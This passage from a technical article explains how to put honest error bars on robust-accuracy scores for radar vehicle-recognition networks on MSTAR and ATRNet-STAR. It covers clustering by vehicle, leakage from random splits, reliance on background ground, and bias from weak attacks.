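| Assumed *r* | Standard deviation between vehicles | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width of 95% interval | Half-width with *t* multiplier |
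|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1 | 2,425 | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.01 | 4.3 points | 3.4 | 710 | 3.2 points | 3.7 points |
| 0.05 | 9.7 points | 13.1 | 185 | 6.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 0.10 | 13.7 points | 25.2 | 96 | 8.6 points | 10.0 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the width of the interval, because each chip shares a cluster with about 240 others. If a tester ignored the clustering and reported a margin of ±1.7 points, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 71% of the time at $r = 0.01$, 41% at 0.05 and 30% at 0.10.

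Because the vehicles do not all have the same number of chips, *m* is usually replaced with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by *n*. Here that gives 248.6 instead of 242.5, which changes the half-widths by at most about a tenth of a point. The Wilson interval can be corrected too, by replacing *n* with the effective sample size of 185 and *k* with 75% of that. For $r = 0.05$, the corrected interval runs from 68.3% to 80.7%.

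The last column is for testers who do not know *r* and have to estimate the spread from the ten vehicles. A standard deviation computed from ten values is typically off by about a quarter. The *t* distribution accounts for that error, unlike the normal multiplier of 1.96. Its degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of vehicles, so ten vehicles give nine degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.26, which makes the interval 15% wider. The multiplier rises to 2.78 for five vehicles and 4.30 for three. Because it depends on the number of vehicles rather than the number of chips, the normal multiplier is too small even with 2,425 chips.

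### Correlation that fades with angle

The design effect above assumes that two chips of one tank are equally alike whether the views are one degree apart or 180. Neighbouring views are surely more alike than that, and distant ones less. A simple alternative gives adjacent chips a correlation of *r*, chips two steps apart $r^2$, chips three steps apart $r^3$, and so on. Each chip has one neighbour on either side at every distance, so the variance is multiplied by

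$$1 + 2(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

and the effective sample size is $n(1-r)/(1+r)$. If adjacent chips have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,425 chips are worth 808 independent ones and the interval around 75% is 3.0 points either way. At 0.8 they are worth 269, and the interval is 5.2 points either way. By contrast, if *all* chips of a vehicle had a correlation of 0.5, the whole set would be worth 20 images. Anyone who quotes a correlation therefore has to say which pattern it belongs to.

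Denser sampling adds little information under this pattern too. If adjacent chips are about 1.5 degrees apart and have a correlation of 0.8, each vehicle contributes the equivalent of 26.9 independent chips. Doubling the number of chips on the same circle raises the correlation between neighbours to 0.89 and the equivalent number of independent chips per vehicle to only 27.0.

The correlation among real radar chips probably combines the two patterns, with one part that weakens as the viewing angles move apart and another that all chips of a vehicle share. If the score is meant to predict accuracy on new images of the same ten vehicles, only the first part adds uncertainty, because anything peculiar to tank A51, for example, will also be present in its new images. A tester could then divide each vehicle's circle of viewing angles into twelve 30° sectors and treat the 120 sectors as clusters,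 measuring each chip against its own vehicle's score rather than the overall score. If the score is meant to predict accuracy on other vehicles, the shared part adds uncertainty too, and each cluster has to be a whole vehicle.

### Measured correlations

Published class scores allow a rough estimate of *r*. In the earlier example of ten class scores around 75%, the differences between classes had a standard deviation of about 5 points after removing chance variation. Squaring that and dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives an *r* of 0.013.

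Shaya does not report an intraclass correlation, but some of its results allow a rough estimate. In one experiment on 40 civilian vehicle models, the networks were trained on 30 of the models at the depression angle used for testing and on the other ten only at a different angle. Shaya repeated this with four different groups of ten. When the two angles were 15° apart, clean accuracy on the ten ranged from 66.7% to 70.7% across groups and repeat runs. When they were 30° apart, it ranged from 18.5% to 40.5%, mostly because of which ten vehicles were in the group. Average accuracy over ten vehicles varies much less than accuracy on a single vehicle, so individual models must have differed a great deal at 30°. If the groups are treated as random draws, *r* is 0.02 or less at 15° and somewhere near 0.5 at 30°.

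Four groups are far too few to estimate *r* reliably, and none of these chips was attacked. Still, the contrast suggests that *r* depends on the model and the difficulty of the task as much as on the test set. An attack makes the task harder, so robust accuracy may differ between vehicles even when clean accuracy differs little.

Other fields have better measurements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without a correction for clustering on three tests of language models. In two of them, DROP and RACE-H, several questions refer to the same passage. The third, MGSM, puts each mathematics problem in ten languages, which is rather like photographing one vehicle from ten sides. Hong and colleagues made the same comparison for a model that recognises people's activities from their phones' motion sensors. The last column below comes from inverting the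 design effect formula. It is approximate, especially where clusters differ in size, and two of the four tests use a score other than plain accuracy.

| Test | Cluster | Clusters | Average items per cluster | Corrected standard error ÷ uncorrected | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | Text passage | 1,045 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | Mathematics problem | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| DROP | Text passage | 588 | 16 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
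| Phone sensors | Person | 25 | about 370 | 4.7 | 0.06 |

The phone test has the smallest correlation but the largest correction, because its clusters are so big. It is also the most similar to MSTAR in structure, with few clusters and hundreds of items in each. The model scored 77.4%, and Hong and colleagues tested whether its true score exceeded the standard of 75.5%. Treating all items as independent gave a *p*-value below 0.001. With the correction, the *p*-value was 0.18, so the test could not show that the model met the standard.

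### Clustered standard errors

A tester with the result for each chip doesn't need to assume a value for *r*. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that works for any pattern of correlation inside a cluster, as long as the clusters are independent. The calculation has three steps:

1. Score each chip 1 or 0 and subtract the overall score $\hat p$.
2. Add up these differences separately for each vehicle.
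3. Square the vehicle totals, add them, take the square root and divide by *n*.

With $y_{ic}$ for the result on chip *i* of vehicle *c*, the formula is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(y_{ic}-\hat p)\Bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring a vehicle's total gives the square of each chip's difference plus the product of every pair of differences. If the chips are independent, the products cancel on average, leaving the binomial standard error. The standard error grows if the classifier tends to get a vehicle's chips right or wrong together, because most of the products are then positive. Miller calls the result a "sliding scale" between full independence and the case where each cluster amounts to a single observation.

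In an invented example, ten vehicles with 200 chips each have robust accuracies of 88, 84, 82, 79, 77, 75, 72, 69, 65 and 59%, which average 75%. The binomial standard error on 2,000 chips is 0.97 points, and the normal interval runs from 73.1% to 76.9%. The clustered standard error is calculated from each vehicle's total deviation from the average. The first vehicle is 13 points above the average, so its total is 200 × 0.13 = 26, and the last is 16 points below, so its total is −32. The totals for all ten vehicles give a standard error of 2.68 points and an interval from 69.7% to 80.3%.

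Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because the formula compares each vehicle with an average calculated from the same ten vehicles. Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$ corrects for this and gives 2.83 points. With the *t* multiplier of 2.26, the final interval is 68.6% to 81.4%, more than three times as wide as the binomial interval. The spread between the vehicles corresponds to an *r* of about 0.04.

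Because the clusters here are equal in size, the corrected standard error is the standard deviation of the ten vehicle scores divided by the square root of ten. A reader can compute it from a published table of class scores without the individual results.

As with the normal interval, the standard error is zero if the model classifies every chip correctly. It is also zero if the ten vehicles happen to have the same score, and with few vehicles it can fall below the binomial value by chance. Results for chips of one vehicle are unlikely to be less alike than those for chips of different vehicles, so in such cases it is sensible to report the wider of the two intervals.

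### Resampling whole vehicles

The bootstrap can account for clusters by drawing vehicles instead of chips. Each artificial test set then consists of ten vehicles drawn with replacement, with all their chips, so a vehicle drawn twice counts twice and some vehicles are left out. Drawing single chips would break up the clusters and give the same result as the binomial formula. Miller similarly advises drawing whole clusters when estimating variance from only part of a test set.

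The method needs no formula, so it is convenient for complicated scores, but it does not solve the problem of having few vehicles. A typical draw leaves out three or four of the ten vehicles, and the interval for the invented example would be close to the clustered interval before the two small-sample corrections, 69.7% to 80.3%. Hong and colleagues say that refined versions of the cluster bootstrap might help when there are few clusters, but they did not test them.

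In MSTAR, a draw that leaves out tank A51 leaves out the entire T62 class, so the artificial test sets vary in which types they contain. To keep the same ten types in every set, the tester has to draw within each type. But with only one vehicle per type, every draw returns the same vehicles, so the interval no longer includes any variation between vehicles.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model treats the vehicles' true accuracies as draws from a distribution and estimates the average of that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues propose the following version, which takes vehicles in place of their groups of related questions:

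$$\theta_c \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\bigr), \qquad k_c \sim \text{Binomial}(m_c, \theta_c).$$

Here $\theta$ is the true average robust accuracy, $\theta_c$ is the true accuracy for vehicle *c*, and $k_c$ is the number of its $m_c$ chips that the model classified correctly. *d* controls how alike the vehicles are, and the intraclass correlation is $1/(d+1)$. To compute the interval, software draws many pairs of $\theta$ and *d* from their prior distributions, weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of $\theta$. The interval stays between 0% and 100% and has a nonzero width even when the model classifies every chip correctly.

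In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals had the wrong coverage on small sets, even with clustered standard errors, and that only the hierarchical Bayesian model had correct coverage at every size. The comparison somewhat favours their method because they generated the data from the same distributions they used as priors, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has correct average coverage. When they used data from other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals.

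The prior needs changing for radar chips. Bowyer and colleagues give *d* an exponential distribution with mean 1, which may suit questions about a shared text but implies very strong correlation, with only about a one in 8,000 chance that *r* is below 0.1. In the invented example, where the data suggest an *r* of about 0.04, this prior would raise the most plausible value to about 0.17 and widen the interval considerably. A uniform prior on *r* would be more neutral. With ten vehicles, the choice of prior still affects the result somewhat, so a careful tester would compute the interval under two or three priors and report how much it changes.

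### How well the corrected intervals work

Hong and colleagues tested clustered standard errors on simulated data with 50, 100 or 200 clusters, each with 100 to 300 results. They generated 2,000 test sets for each setting and measured coverage, which is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true score. They gave each result a hidden variable and correlated these variables within each cluster, either equally or less strongly with distance. The table gives the coverage for accuracy in the simulations with two equally common classes.

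| Pattern and hidden correlation | Ignoring clusters, 50–200 clusters | Clustered, 50–200 clusters | Clustered, 25 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 0.8 | 20–24% | 94–95% | 93% |
| Equal, 0.5 | 40–43% | 94–95% | 93% |
| Fading, 0.8 | 83–84% | 93–95% | 94% |
| Fading, 0.5 | 93–94% | 94–95% | 93% |

Across all the scores examined, intervals not corrected for a strong equal correlation contained the true value between 13% and 45% of the time. Adding more clusters did not improve this coverage, because the uncorrected interval and the true error shrink at the same rate.

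The right-or-wrong results were much less correlated than the hidden variables behind them, so hidden correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 are less extreme than they sound next to the values assumed for MSTAR. Calculated from the reported standard errors, the intraclass correlation of the results was about 0.06 for a hidden correlation of 0.5 and a little over 0.2 for 0.8. The second row of the table is therefore close to the middle case in the MSTAR example, where the design effect formula predicted coverage of 41%.

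Correlation that fades with angle had much less effect on the interval. If chips of one vehicle were correlated only with chips at neighbouring angles, a binomial interval might be only moderately too narrow. The correlation shared by all chips of a vehicle makes the interval far too narrow, and it is the part that matters for predicting performance on other vehicles.

An appendix to the paper reports the simulations with 25 clusters, the smallest number tested. The clustered intervals for accuracy contained the true value 91 to 94% of the time across all settings. Coverage was lower for scores that depend on a less common class. When that class made up a fifth of the data and the correlation was equal, coverage was about 85% for its precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. When the class made up 1% of the data, coverage for the combined F1 score fell as low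 as 41%. Hong and colleagues advise stricter thresholds when such small studies are unavoidable.

MSTAR has ten vehicles, far fewer than the simulation covered. In theory, if vehicle scores follow a bell curve and clusters are equal in size, a clustered interval with the normal multiplier and no small-sample correction should cover the truth about 93% of the time with 25 clusters, which agrees with the simulation, and about 90% with ten. The two corrections in the invented example bring coverage back to 95%. The bell-curve assumption is least plausible for scores near 0% or 100%, where nine vehicles may be almost perfect and one may fail badly. A sample of ten vehicles can easily miss the kind that fails, and then no correction computed from those ten will reveal it.

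### Vehicles, types and campaigns

The standard MSTAR test has one vehicle of each type. If the T-62 chips score 59% and the 2S1 chips 88%, the T-62 may be a harder type to recognise under attack, or tank A51 may be an unusually difficult T-62. The data fit both explanations equally well. A tester may want to predict the score on ten *other* vehicles of the same ten types. If the whole spread in the invented example came from differences between types, it would recur with the new vehicles, and the uncertainty would be about 1.9 points either way. If the spread came entirely from differences between individual vehicles, the uncertainty would be about 6.4 points. The clustered interval assumes that individual vehicles account for all the spread, so it is likely to be too wide for this purpose, but how much too wide can't be determined from the ten scores.

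This can be measured for one type, the T72. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021) uses a separate public MSTAR collection with eight T72 variants, and the larger standard test has three more tanks. A developer could train on number 132 alone, attack chips of the other ten, and measure how much robust accuracy varies from tank to tank. If the true standard deviation were 5 points, and the same for the other nine types, the uncertainty in the invented example would be close to 4 points either way. Applying the T72 figure to the other types is a guess, because robust accuracy may vary more or less among bulldozers than among tanks.

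A correction for clustering also does not move the centre of the interval. It treats the ten test vehicles as a random sample of vehicles, but the model was trained on those same ten. If models do better on vehicles they have seen, the whole interval is too high. Testing on the ten unseen T72s would also reveal that shift.

Campaigns pose the same problem one level up. Suppose that a test set covers *S* campaigns and *V* vehicles, with equal numbers of vehicles in each campaign and of chips for each vehicle. The variance of the score is then roughly

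$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{campaign}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{vehicle}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{chip}}}{n},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance that arises at that level. More chips shrink only the last term. More vehicles from the same campaign also shrink the middle one, but leave the first unchanged. If true accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points between campaigns, a test set from one campaign would carry an uncertainty of nearly 10 points either way from that source alone.

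The first term can't be estimated from a single campaign. With the campaign as the only cluster, the clustered formula sums every chip's difference from the overall score. That sum is always zero, so the standard error is also zero. MSTAR's two campaigns help little, because the *t* multiplier for two clusters is 12.7 and each type in the standard test comes from only one campaign, so differences between campaigns can't be told apart from differences between types. Collecting the same vehicles at several sites would separate the two. Each chip would then share a vehicle with some images and a site with others. Hong and colleagues' method doesn't cover this crossed pattern, for which they point to multi-way clustering.

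## Checking what a test set from one campaign can hide

A confidence interval measures random error, the amount by which a score would vary if the tester drew other images, vehicles or sites of the same kind. Bias is an error that would recur in every such draw. If the test chips resemble the training chips more closely than anything the system will meet in service, every fresh test set from the same source will be too easy by about the same amount. Write *p* for the robust accuracy in service and *b* for the bias. The average squared error of the score is

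$$E\bigl[(\hat p-p)^2\bigr] = b^2 + \text{Var}(\hat p).$$

Adding more chips reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias *b*, and neither does correcting for clustering. Suppose a model would classify 75% of attacked chips correctly in service but 80% under the test conditions. A nominal 95% interval from the test would contain the in-service accuracy of 75% about 86% of the time with 50 independent chips, 58% of the time with 200, and almost never with 2,425.

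In a test set from a single campaign, bias is most likely to come from test chips that nearly duplicate training chips, or from ground around the vehicle that reveals its type. Testers can check for both, usually with a few extra training runs.

### Random splits and near-duplicate chips

The standard MSTAR test separates training chips from test chips by depression angle, but some researchers pool the chips and divide them at random. In *SRAW-Attack*, for example, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) randomly divide the chips of ten MSTAR classes three to one and run their attacks on the smaller part. A random split works badly here because neighbouring chips of a vehicle are near-duplicates, though it is good practice for unrelated photographs.

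With a three-to-one split, each neighbour of a test chip has a 3/4 chance of being in the training set. The chance that the training set contains at least one of the two adjacent views is $1-(1/4)^2$, or 94%. Counting two views on either side, it is 99.6%. Machine-learning researchers call it leakage when training data contains information about the test images. A model can then do well on the test by memorising pictures, which will not help it with a view it has never seen.

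Leakage could also inflate robust accuracy through adversarial training. If the training set includes a chip of the same tank from one degree away, the model has in effect trained on the attacked test chip. The size of this effect on MSTAR is unknown. It would barely show in clean accuracy, which is already about 99% on the standard split, but robust accuracy usually has more room to rise.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset, also uses a random split for its main test, with 70% of the chips of its 40 types of civilian vehicle for training and 30% for testing. Its views are further apart than MSTAR's, at 5° in the city and 30° elsewhere. But the radar recorded each view in four polarizations, which are combinations of the directions in which the wave vibrates on leaving and returning, and each polarization became a separate chip. The chance that the training set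 contains at least one of the other three chips of a test chip's view is $1-0.3^3$, or 97%. Those chips are useful to a network, since ConvNeXt, a modern image-recognition network, correctly classified 83.1% of the chips in the other three polarizations after training on only one.

To check for leakage, a tester can split the data into blocks, assign each block entirely to training or testing, and retrain. The blocks can be the same 30° sectors of each vehicle's circle that served as clusters. Discarding a few chips at the sector boundaries ensures that no test chip has an immediate neighbour in training. If robust accuracy is much lower than with a random split of the same size, leakage is a likely cause. Some of the drop would occur even without leakage, because the model now has to recognise vehicles from parts of the circle it has not seen.

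That genuine loss is smaller when the held-out sectors are small and spread around the circle than when they form one large gap. Liu and colleagues also trained networks on azimuths from 0° to 60° and tested them on the rest, where ConvNeXt scored 21.1%. Its best result was 36.6%, between 300° and 360°, a range that adjoins the training range and is roughly its mirror image for a symmetrical vehicle.

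### Splits by vehicle, angle, site and campaign

Sector splits still use the same vehicles and the same ground for training and testing. To support a wider claim, the tester has to keep the relevant vehicle, angle, site or campaign out of training altogether.

| Kept out of training | What the score is evidence for | Possible with MSTAR? |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors of azimuth | New views of the same vehicles | Yes |
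| A depression angle | Other viewing geometries | A two-degree gap for all ten types, larger gaps for only some |
| Whole vehicles | Other vehicles of the same type | Only for the BMP2 and T72 |
| A site | Other ground and surroundings | No, because each type in the standard test comes from one site |
| A campaign | Another season, crew and radar set-up | No, for the same reason |

The two-degree gap in the standard test is small. Shaya measured the effect of larger gaps on ATRNet-STAR, training every network on 230 chips per class regardless of the mix of angles. Networks trained at a single depression angle scored 83 to 89% on held-out chips at that angle. Accuracy averaged about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Training at more angles did not help when the total number of chips stayed the same.

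In the depression-angle test by Liu and colleagues, ConvNeXt scored 43.1%, against 96.0% on the random split. But it was trained on only 24,361 chips for the depression-angle test, compared with 68,091 for the random split, so the gap may reflect the smaller training set as well as the change in angle.

The score also depends on which vehicle models the tester leaves out of training at the test angle. With a 45° gap, Shaya's network scored 22.4% when it had seen no vehicle at that angle. When it had seen 30 of the 40 models there, its accuracy on the other ten was 9.0%, and it assigned 89.5% of their chips to one of the 30. It had apparently learned to use the angle as a clue to the class. A tester who expects a fielded system to lack a few vehicles at some angles should therefore hold out only a few vehicles at those angles, because holding out every vehicle would overstate accuracy.

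*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, split data by campaign in the laboratory. It used radar images of three scale-model vehicles, collected in three periods with different backgrounds, and put each period entirely into training or testing. The network scored 92.5% on this split and 98.2% on the standard MSTAR test, even though the laboratory test had only three classes instead of ten. Without artificially varied training images, it scored 78.5% and 95.5% respectively. Besides the background, the turret positions and depression angles also changed between training and testing.

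### How much the ground gives away

The MSTAR chips of a vehicle type often all show the same background (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*). A network that has learned the background instead of the vehicle will therefore still score well. Schumacher and colleagues, according to Shaya, showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by using this shared background, and warned against extrapolating the results to real conditions.

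A background-only control measures how well a network can identify vehicles from the ground around them. The tester blanks out the vehicle in every training and test chip and trains a network on what remains. Shaya did this with a ConvNeXt network pretrained on photographs and averaged the results of three training runs. Blanking the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 MSTAR chip left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 99.1% on whole chips. Guessing evenly among the ten types would give 10%, and always answering "BMP2" would give 18% on the larger version of the test set, which Shaya used.

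Visible shadows probably explain little of the score. MSTAR pixels are about 20 centimetres apart, so the blanked square extends nearly ten metres from the vehicle's centre and covers most shadows. A 64-pixel square leaves more of the shadow in view, but accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.9%. The difference between the two collection sites cannot explain the score either, because a network that could only tell Alabama from Florida could name just one vehicle type correctly at each site, and those two types make up well under half of the chips. The score may instead reflect differences in the ground, which presumably varies from one parking place to the next.

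On ATRNet-STAR's random split, Shaya's background-only network scored 63.3% with 40 classes, where guessing would give 2.5%. Vehicles in this set are not centred, so the position of the blanked square could have been a clue, but a network trained on the position alone scored only 5.2%.

The matching control keeps the square and blanks everything else. Target-only accuracy was 98.5% on MSTAR and 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR, where whole chips gave 90.8%. The vehicle is therefore enough for a high score, but to a large extent the ground is too. These percentages aren't shares of the full score, because the two regions contain overlapping information. The "target-only" images also include more than the target. A typical ATRNet-STAR vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide, while the square is 80 pixels wide, so about two thirds of the square lies outside the box.

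Shaya recommends reporting both controls, with the size of the square, beside every accuracy figure. They need two extra training runs per setting.

### Whether ordinary networks use the ground

A high background-only score shows that a network could succeed without using the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole chips does so. Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR chips and blanked regions only during testing. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% with the vehicle hidden, and to 33% with the ground hidden. The second drop may overstate how much the network relies on the ground, because no training chip showed a vehicle surrounded by black, and some of the errors may come from that unfamiliar appearance. The scores for single vehicle types are also hard to interpret. With only the ground visible, the network classified 97% of the ZIL131 trucks correctly, but Belloni and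 colleagues suggest that it may default to that type when the classification is uncertain.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit among ground, vehicle and shadow using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. It adds the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score rises when a given region appears. Let *G* be the ground, *V* the vehicle and *H* the shadow, and let $v$ be the network's score when only the listed regions are visible. The ground's credit is

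$$\phi_G=\tfrac13[v(G)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac16[v(GV)-v(V)]+\tfrac16[v(GH)-v(H)]+\tfrac13[v(GVH)-v(VH)].$$

For example, if we assume that the network would score 10% on a blank image, applying the formula to the accuracies from Belloni and colleagues gives 33 points to the ground, 41.5 to the vehicle and 13.5 to the shadow. The ground's share is 38% of the total.

Li and colleagues used the network's internal score for the correct class instead of accuracy, and filled hidden regions with faint noise. Across eight networks, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest share, a small ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. Part of the cause was that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness varied by vehicle type in much the same way in the training and test sets. Randomising this ratio reduced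 the ground's share, but large networks still used the ground's texture.

By contrast, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) concluded in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* that their MSTAR network relied only on the vehicle and not on the ground. They used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Shaya cites an earlier study that used one of the same heatmap methods and found that its network relied on the ground for six of the ten types. The networks may have differed, in which case a tester has to check each one.

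A direct check on a trained network is to change the ground around the vehicle in the test images. Peng and colleagues kept the vehicle and shadow in each MSTAR test chip and replaced the rest with real ground from a larger scene taken by the same radar. The accuracy of six networks, originally 96 to 98%, fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. Brightening or dimming the original ground by 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4 in signal amplitude, lowered accuracy by 24 to 73 points.

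Cutting and pasting can leave visible edges, which might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the ground. But the vehicles in the pasted chips were evidently still recognisable. Peng and colleagues also trained versions of the same six networks to give similar internal responses when the ground changes, and these versions lost less than 5 points on the pasted chips and at most 1.3 points on the ordinary test.

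### ATRNet-STAR and a change of scene

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a drone-mounted radar to image vehicles in a city, a factory area, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil, at four depression angles and in two frequency bands, and they placed the vehicles off-centre in the chips. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan (2026) counts centred targets among the features that make MSTAR artificially easy. In preliminary tests on ATRNet-STAR, Milligan found that shifting and rotating the targets reduced accuracy substantially.

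The random split has 29,284 test chips, so the binomial interval around any score is at most about 0.6 points either way. The set's design is more valuable than its size, however, because all 40 types appear in the city, the factory area and the sandstone terrain. A tester can therefore hold out a scene without losing any types, which MSTAR does not allow.

But tens of thousands of chips from five scenes are evidence about only those five scenes. One project collected all the chips, mostly on dry nights with a light wind, and none shows a military vehicle. Liu and colleagues write that they could not move the vehicles often because of cost and time. Within a scene, the ground around a vehicle can therefore still identify it, and a random split puts chips of the same parking place in both the training and test sets. This probably explains much of the 63.3% that Shaya's network scored without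 seeing the vehicles.

The official scene split removes that help. Shaya trained networks on 19,584 chips from the sandstone and bare-soil scenes and tested them on 77,791 chips from the other three scenes.

| What the network saw | Held-out chips, training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Accuracy on whole chips was similarly low in all three new scenes, between 20.0% and 23.9%, so no single scene accounts for the drop. Removing the background raised accuracy in these scenes by 8 points, because the network had learned to rely on features of the ground that led to errors in the new scenes.

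The target-only network also fell by 64 points, so background cues probably do not explain most of the drop, although the target-only square still contains some ground. Trees and buildings in the new scenes hide parts of some vehicles and add their own echoes. The 96.8% may also be too high, because the held-out chips come from the same scenes as the training chips and probably include near-duplicates.

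All of these results, on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, are for clean accuracy. None of the experiments attacked the images.

### What this implies for robust accuracy

No one appears to have published measurements of robust accuracy on SAR chips with the vehicle or the ground removed, or after a change of scene. Robust accuracy in new scenes cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is low there. It is less certain whether background cues also inflate robust accuracy in scenes the model saw in training.

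Backgrounds could easily inflate robust accuracy if the attack only affects the vehicle. The simulated reflectors in *FACTUAL*, for example, all lie within the target's region of the image. A network that identified a tank by the grass around it would withstand such an attack well and be scored as robust.

Attacks that alter every pixel can change the ground too, so the argument is more complicated. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a model that predicts a number *y* by multiplying each feature of the input *x* by a weight and adding up. With weights $\theta$, the worst attack of size $\varepsilon$ increases the error to

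$$|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q.$$

The last factor measures the size of the weights, and its formula depends on the type of attack. If the budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the factor is the same quantity calculated from the weights. Spreading a weight of 1 evenly over four equally informative features then reduces the factor from 1 to 1/2. Adversarial training therefore encourages the model to use extra cues, including background cues.

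If the budget limits each feature separately, like the 8/255 limit on each pixel, the factor is the sum of the absolute weights, and spreading the weight across features does not help. The model gains from background cues only when they are large compared with the budget, because a large cue needs only a small weight. Ground brightness could be such a cue. If the grass around one vehicle type were 20 steps brighter than the grass around another, an attack limited to 8 steps could not make their average brightness equal.

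Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five sets of photographs. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, though the effect was weaker when the training attacks limited the change to each pixel. When the test images kept the link between background and class, a stronger link raised accuracy under attack. A test set from the same campaign as the training set also keeps that link.

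The effect can also go the other way. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, used theory and artificial data to show that training on images altered within a per-pixel limit can reduce reliance on a misleading cue. This happened when the link between cue and class was moderate, or when the link was very strong but the genuine feature was easier to learn. On MSTAR, Shaya's target-only network did better than the background-only one, so the vehicle may be the easier feature to learn. The results on photographs and the theory therefore do not settle which way the effect would go on radar chips.

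A tester could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by taking a defended network, replacing the ground in the test chips as Peng and colleagues did, and then computing a new attack on each altered chip. The ground has to be replaced first because an attack computed on the original ground may not work on the new one. Clean accuracy on the altered chips would show how much of the loss was not due to the attack.

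### Comparing models within one campaign

One defence of single-campaign tests is that researchers mostly use them to compare models. Every model faces the same chips, so the bias should cancel. For models *A* and *B*, the expected difference in score is

$$(p_A+b_A)-(p_B+b_B)=(p_A-p_B)+(b_A-b_B).$$

The bias cancels in a comparison of two models only if it is equal for both. Shaya compared ConvNeXt with SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1% on MSTAR, but with the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and ConvNeXt 73.3%. SARATR-X was evidently better at using the ground, so the two biases may well differ.

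On ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X finished about half a point ahead on the random split in both studies that compared the two networks. On the scene split, the studies disagree:

| Study | SARATR-X, random split | ConvNeXt, random split | SARATR-X, new scenes | ConvNeXt, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 96.4% | 96.0% | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Shaya | 91.3% | 90.8% | 16.8% | 22.8% |

With 77,791 test chips, chip sampling alone could not produce this reversal. The two studies used the same test chips but trained their networks differently. For instance, Liu and colleagues kept some of the lower layers fixed when training networks of SARATR-X's type, while Shaya retrained the whole network. Shaya concludes that the ranking on new scenes depends on the training recipe. A comparison under "fixed conditions" therefore has to fix the training as well as the test chips. Even then, a half-point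 lead on familiar scenes is weak evidence of which network will do better on new ones.

Liu and colleagues trained ten networks and tested each under several changes, so their full results allow a broader check. The table gives the rank correlation between the networks' order on the random split and their order after each change. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

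| What changed between training and testing | Rank correlation with the random split |
|---|---|
| Radar frequency band | 0.92 |
| Depression angle | 0.92 |
| Polarization | 0.85 |
| Scene | 0.10 |
| Azimuth | −0.24 |

The defence holds for some changes. A developer who chose the best network on the random split would also have chosen well for a different radar band. But for new scenes, ConvNeXt dropped from second place to seventh, and HDANet, a radar network trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, rose from fifth to first. Ten networks are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Two of them also used a different form of the radar data, and excluding them raises the correlation for new scenes from 0.10 to 0.40.

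## Separating attack strength and training variation from sampling error

Robust accuracy has a source of bias that clean accuracy lacks, because the score depends on the strength of the tester's attack. A chip counts as robust when the attack fails to fool the model, but a better attack with the same perturbation budget might have succeeded. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack. Testing more chips narrows the interval but does not reduce this bias.

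### Why a stronger attack can only lower the score

Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of chips on which no change within the budget makes the model answer wrongly. If $\delta_i$ is the change that the tester's attack found for chip *i*, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i].$$

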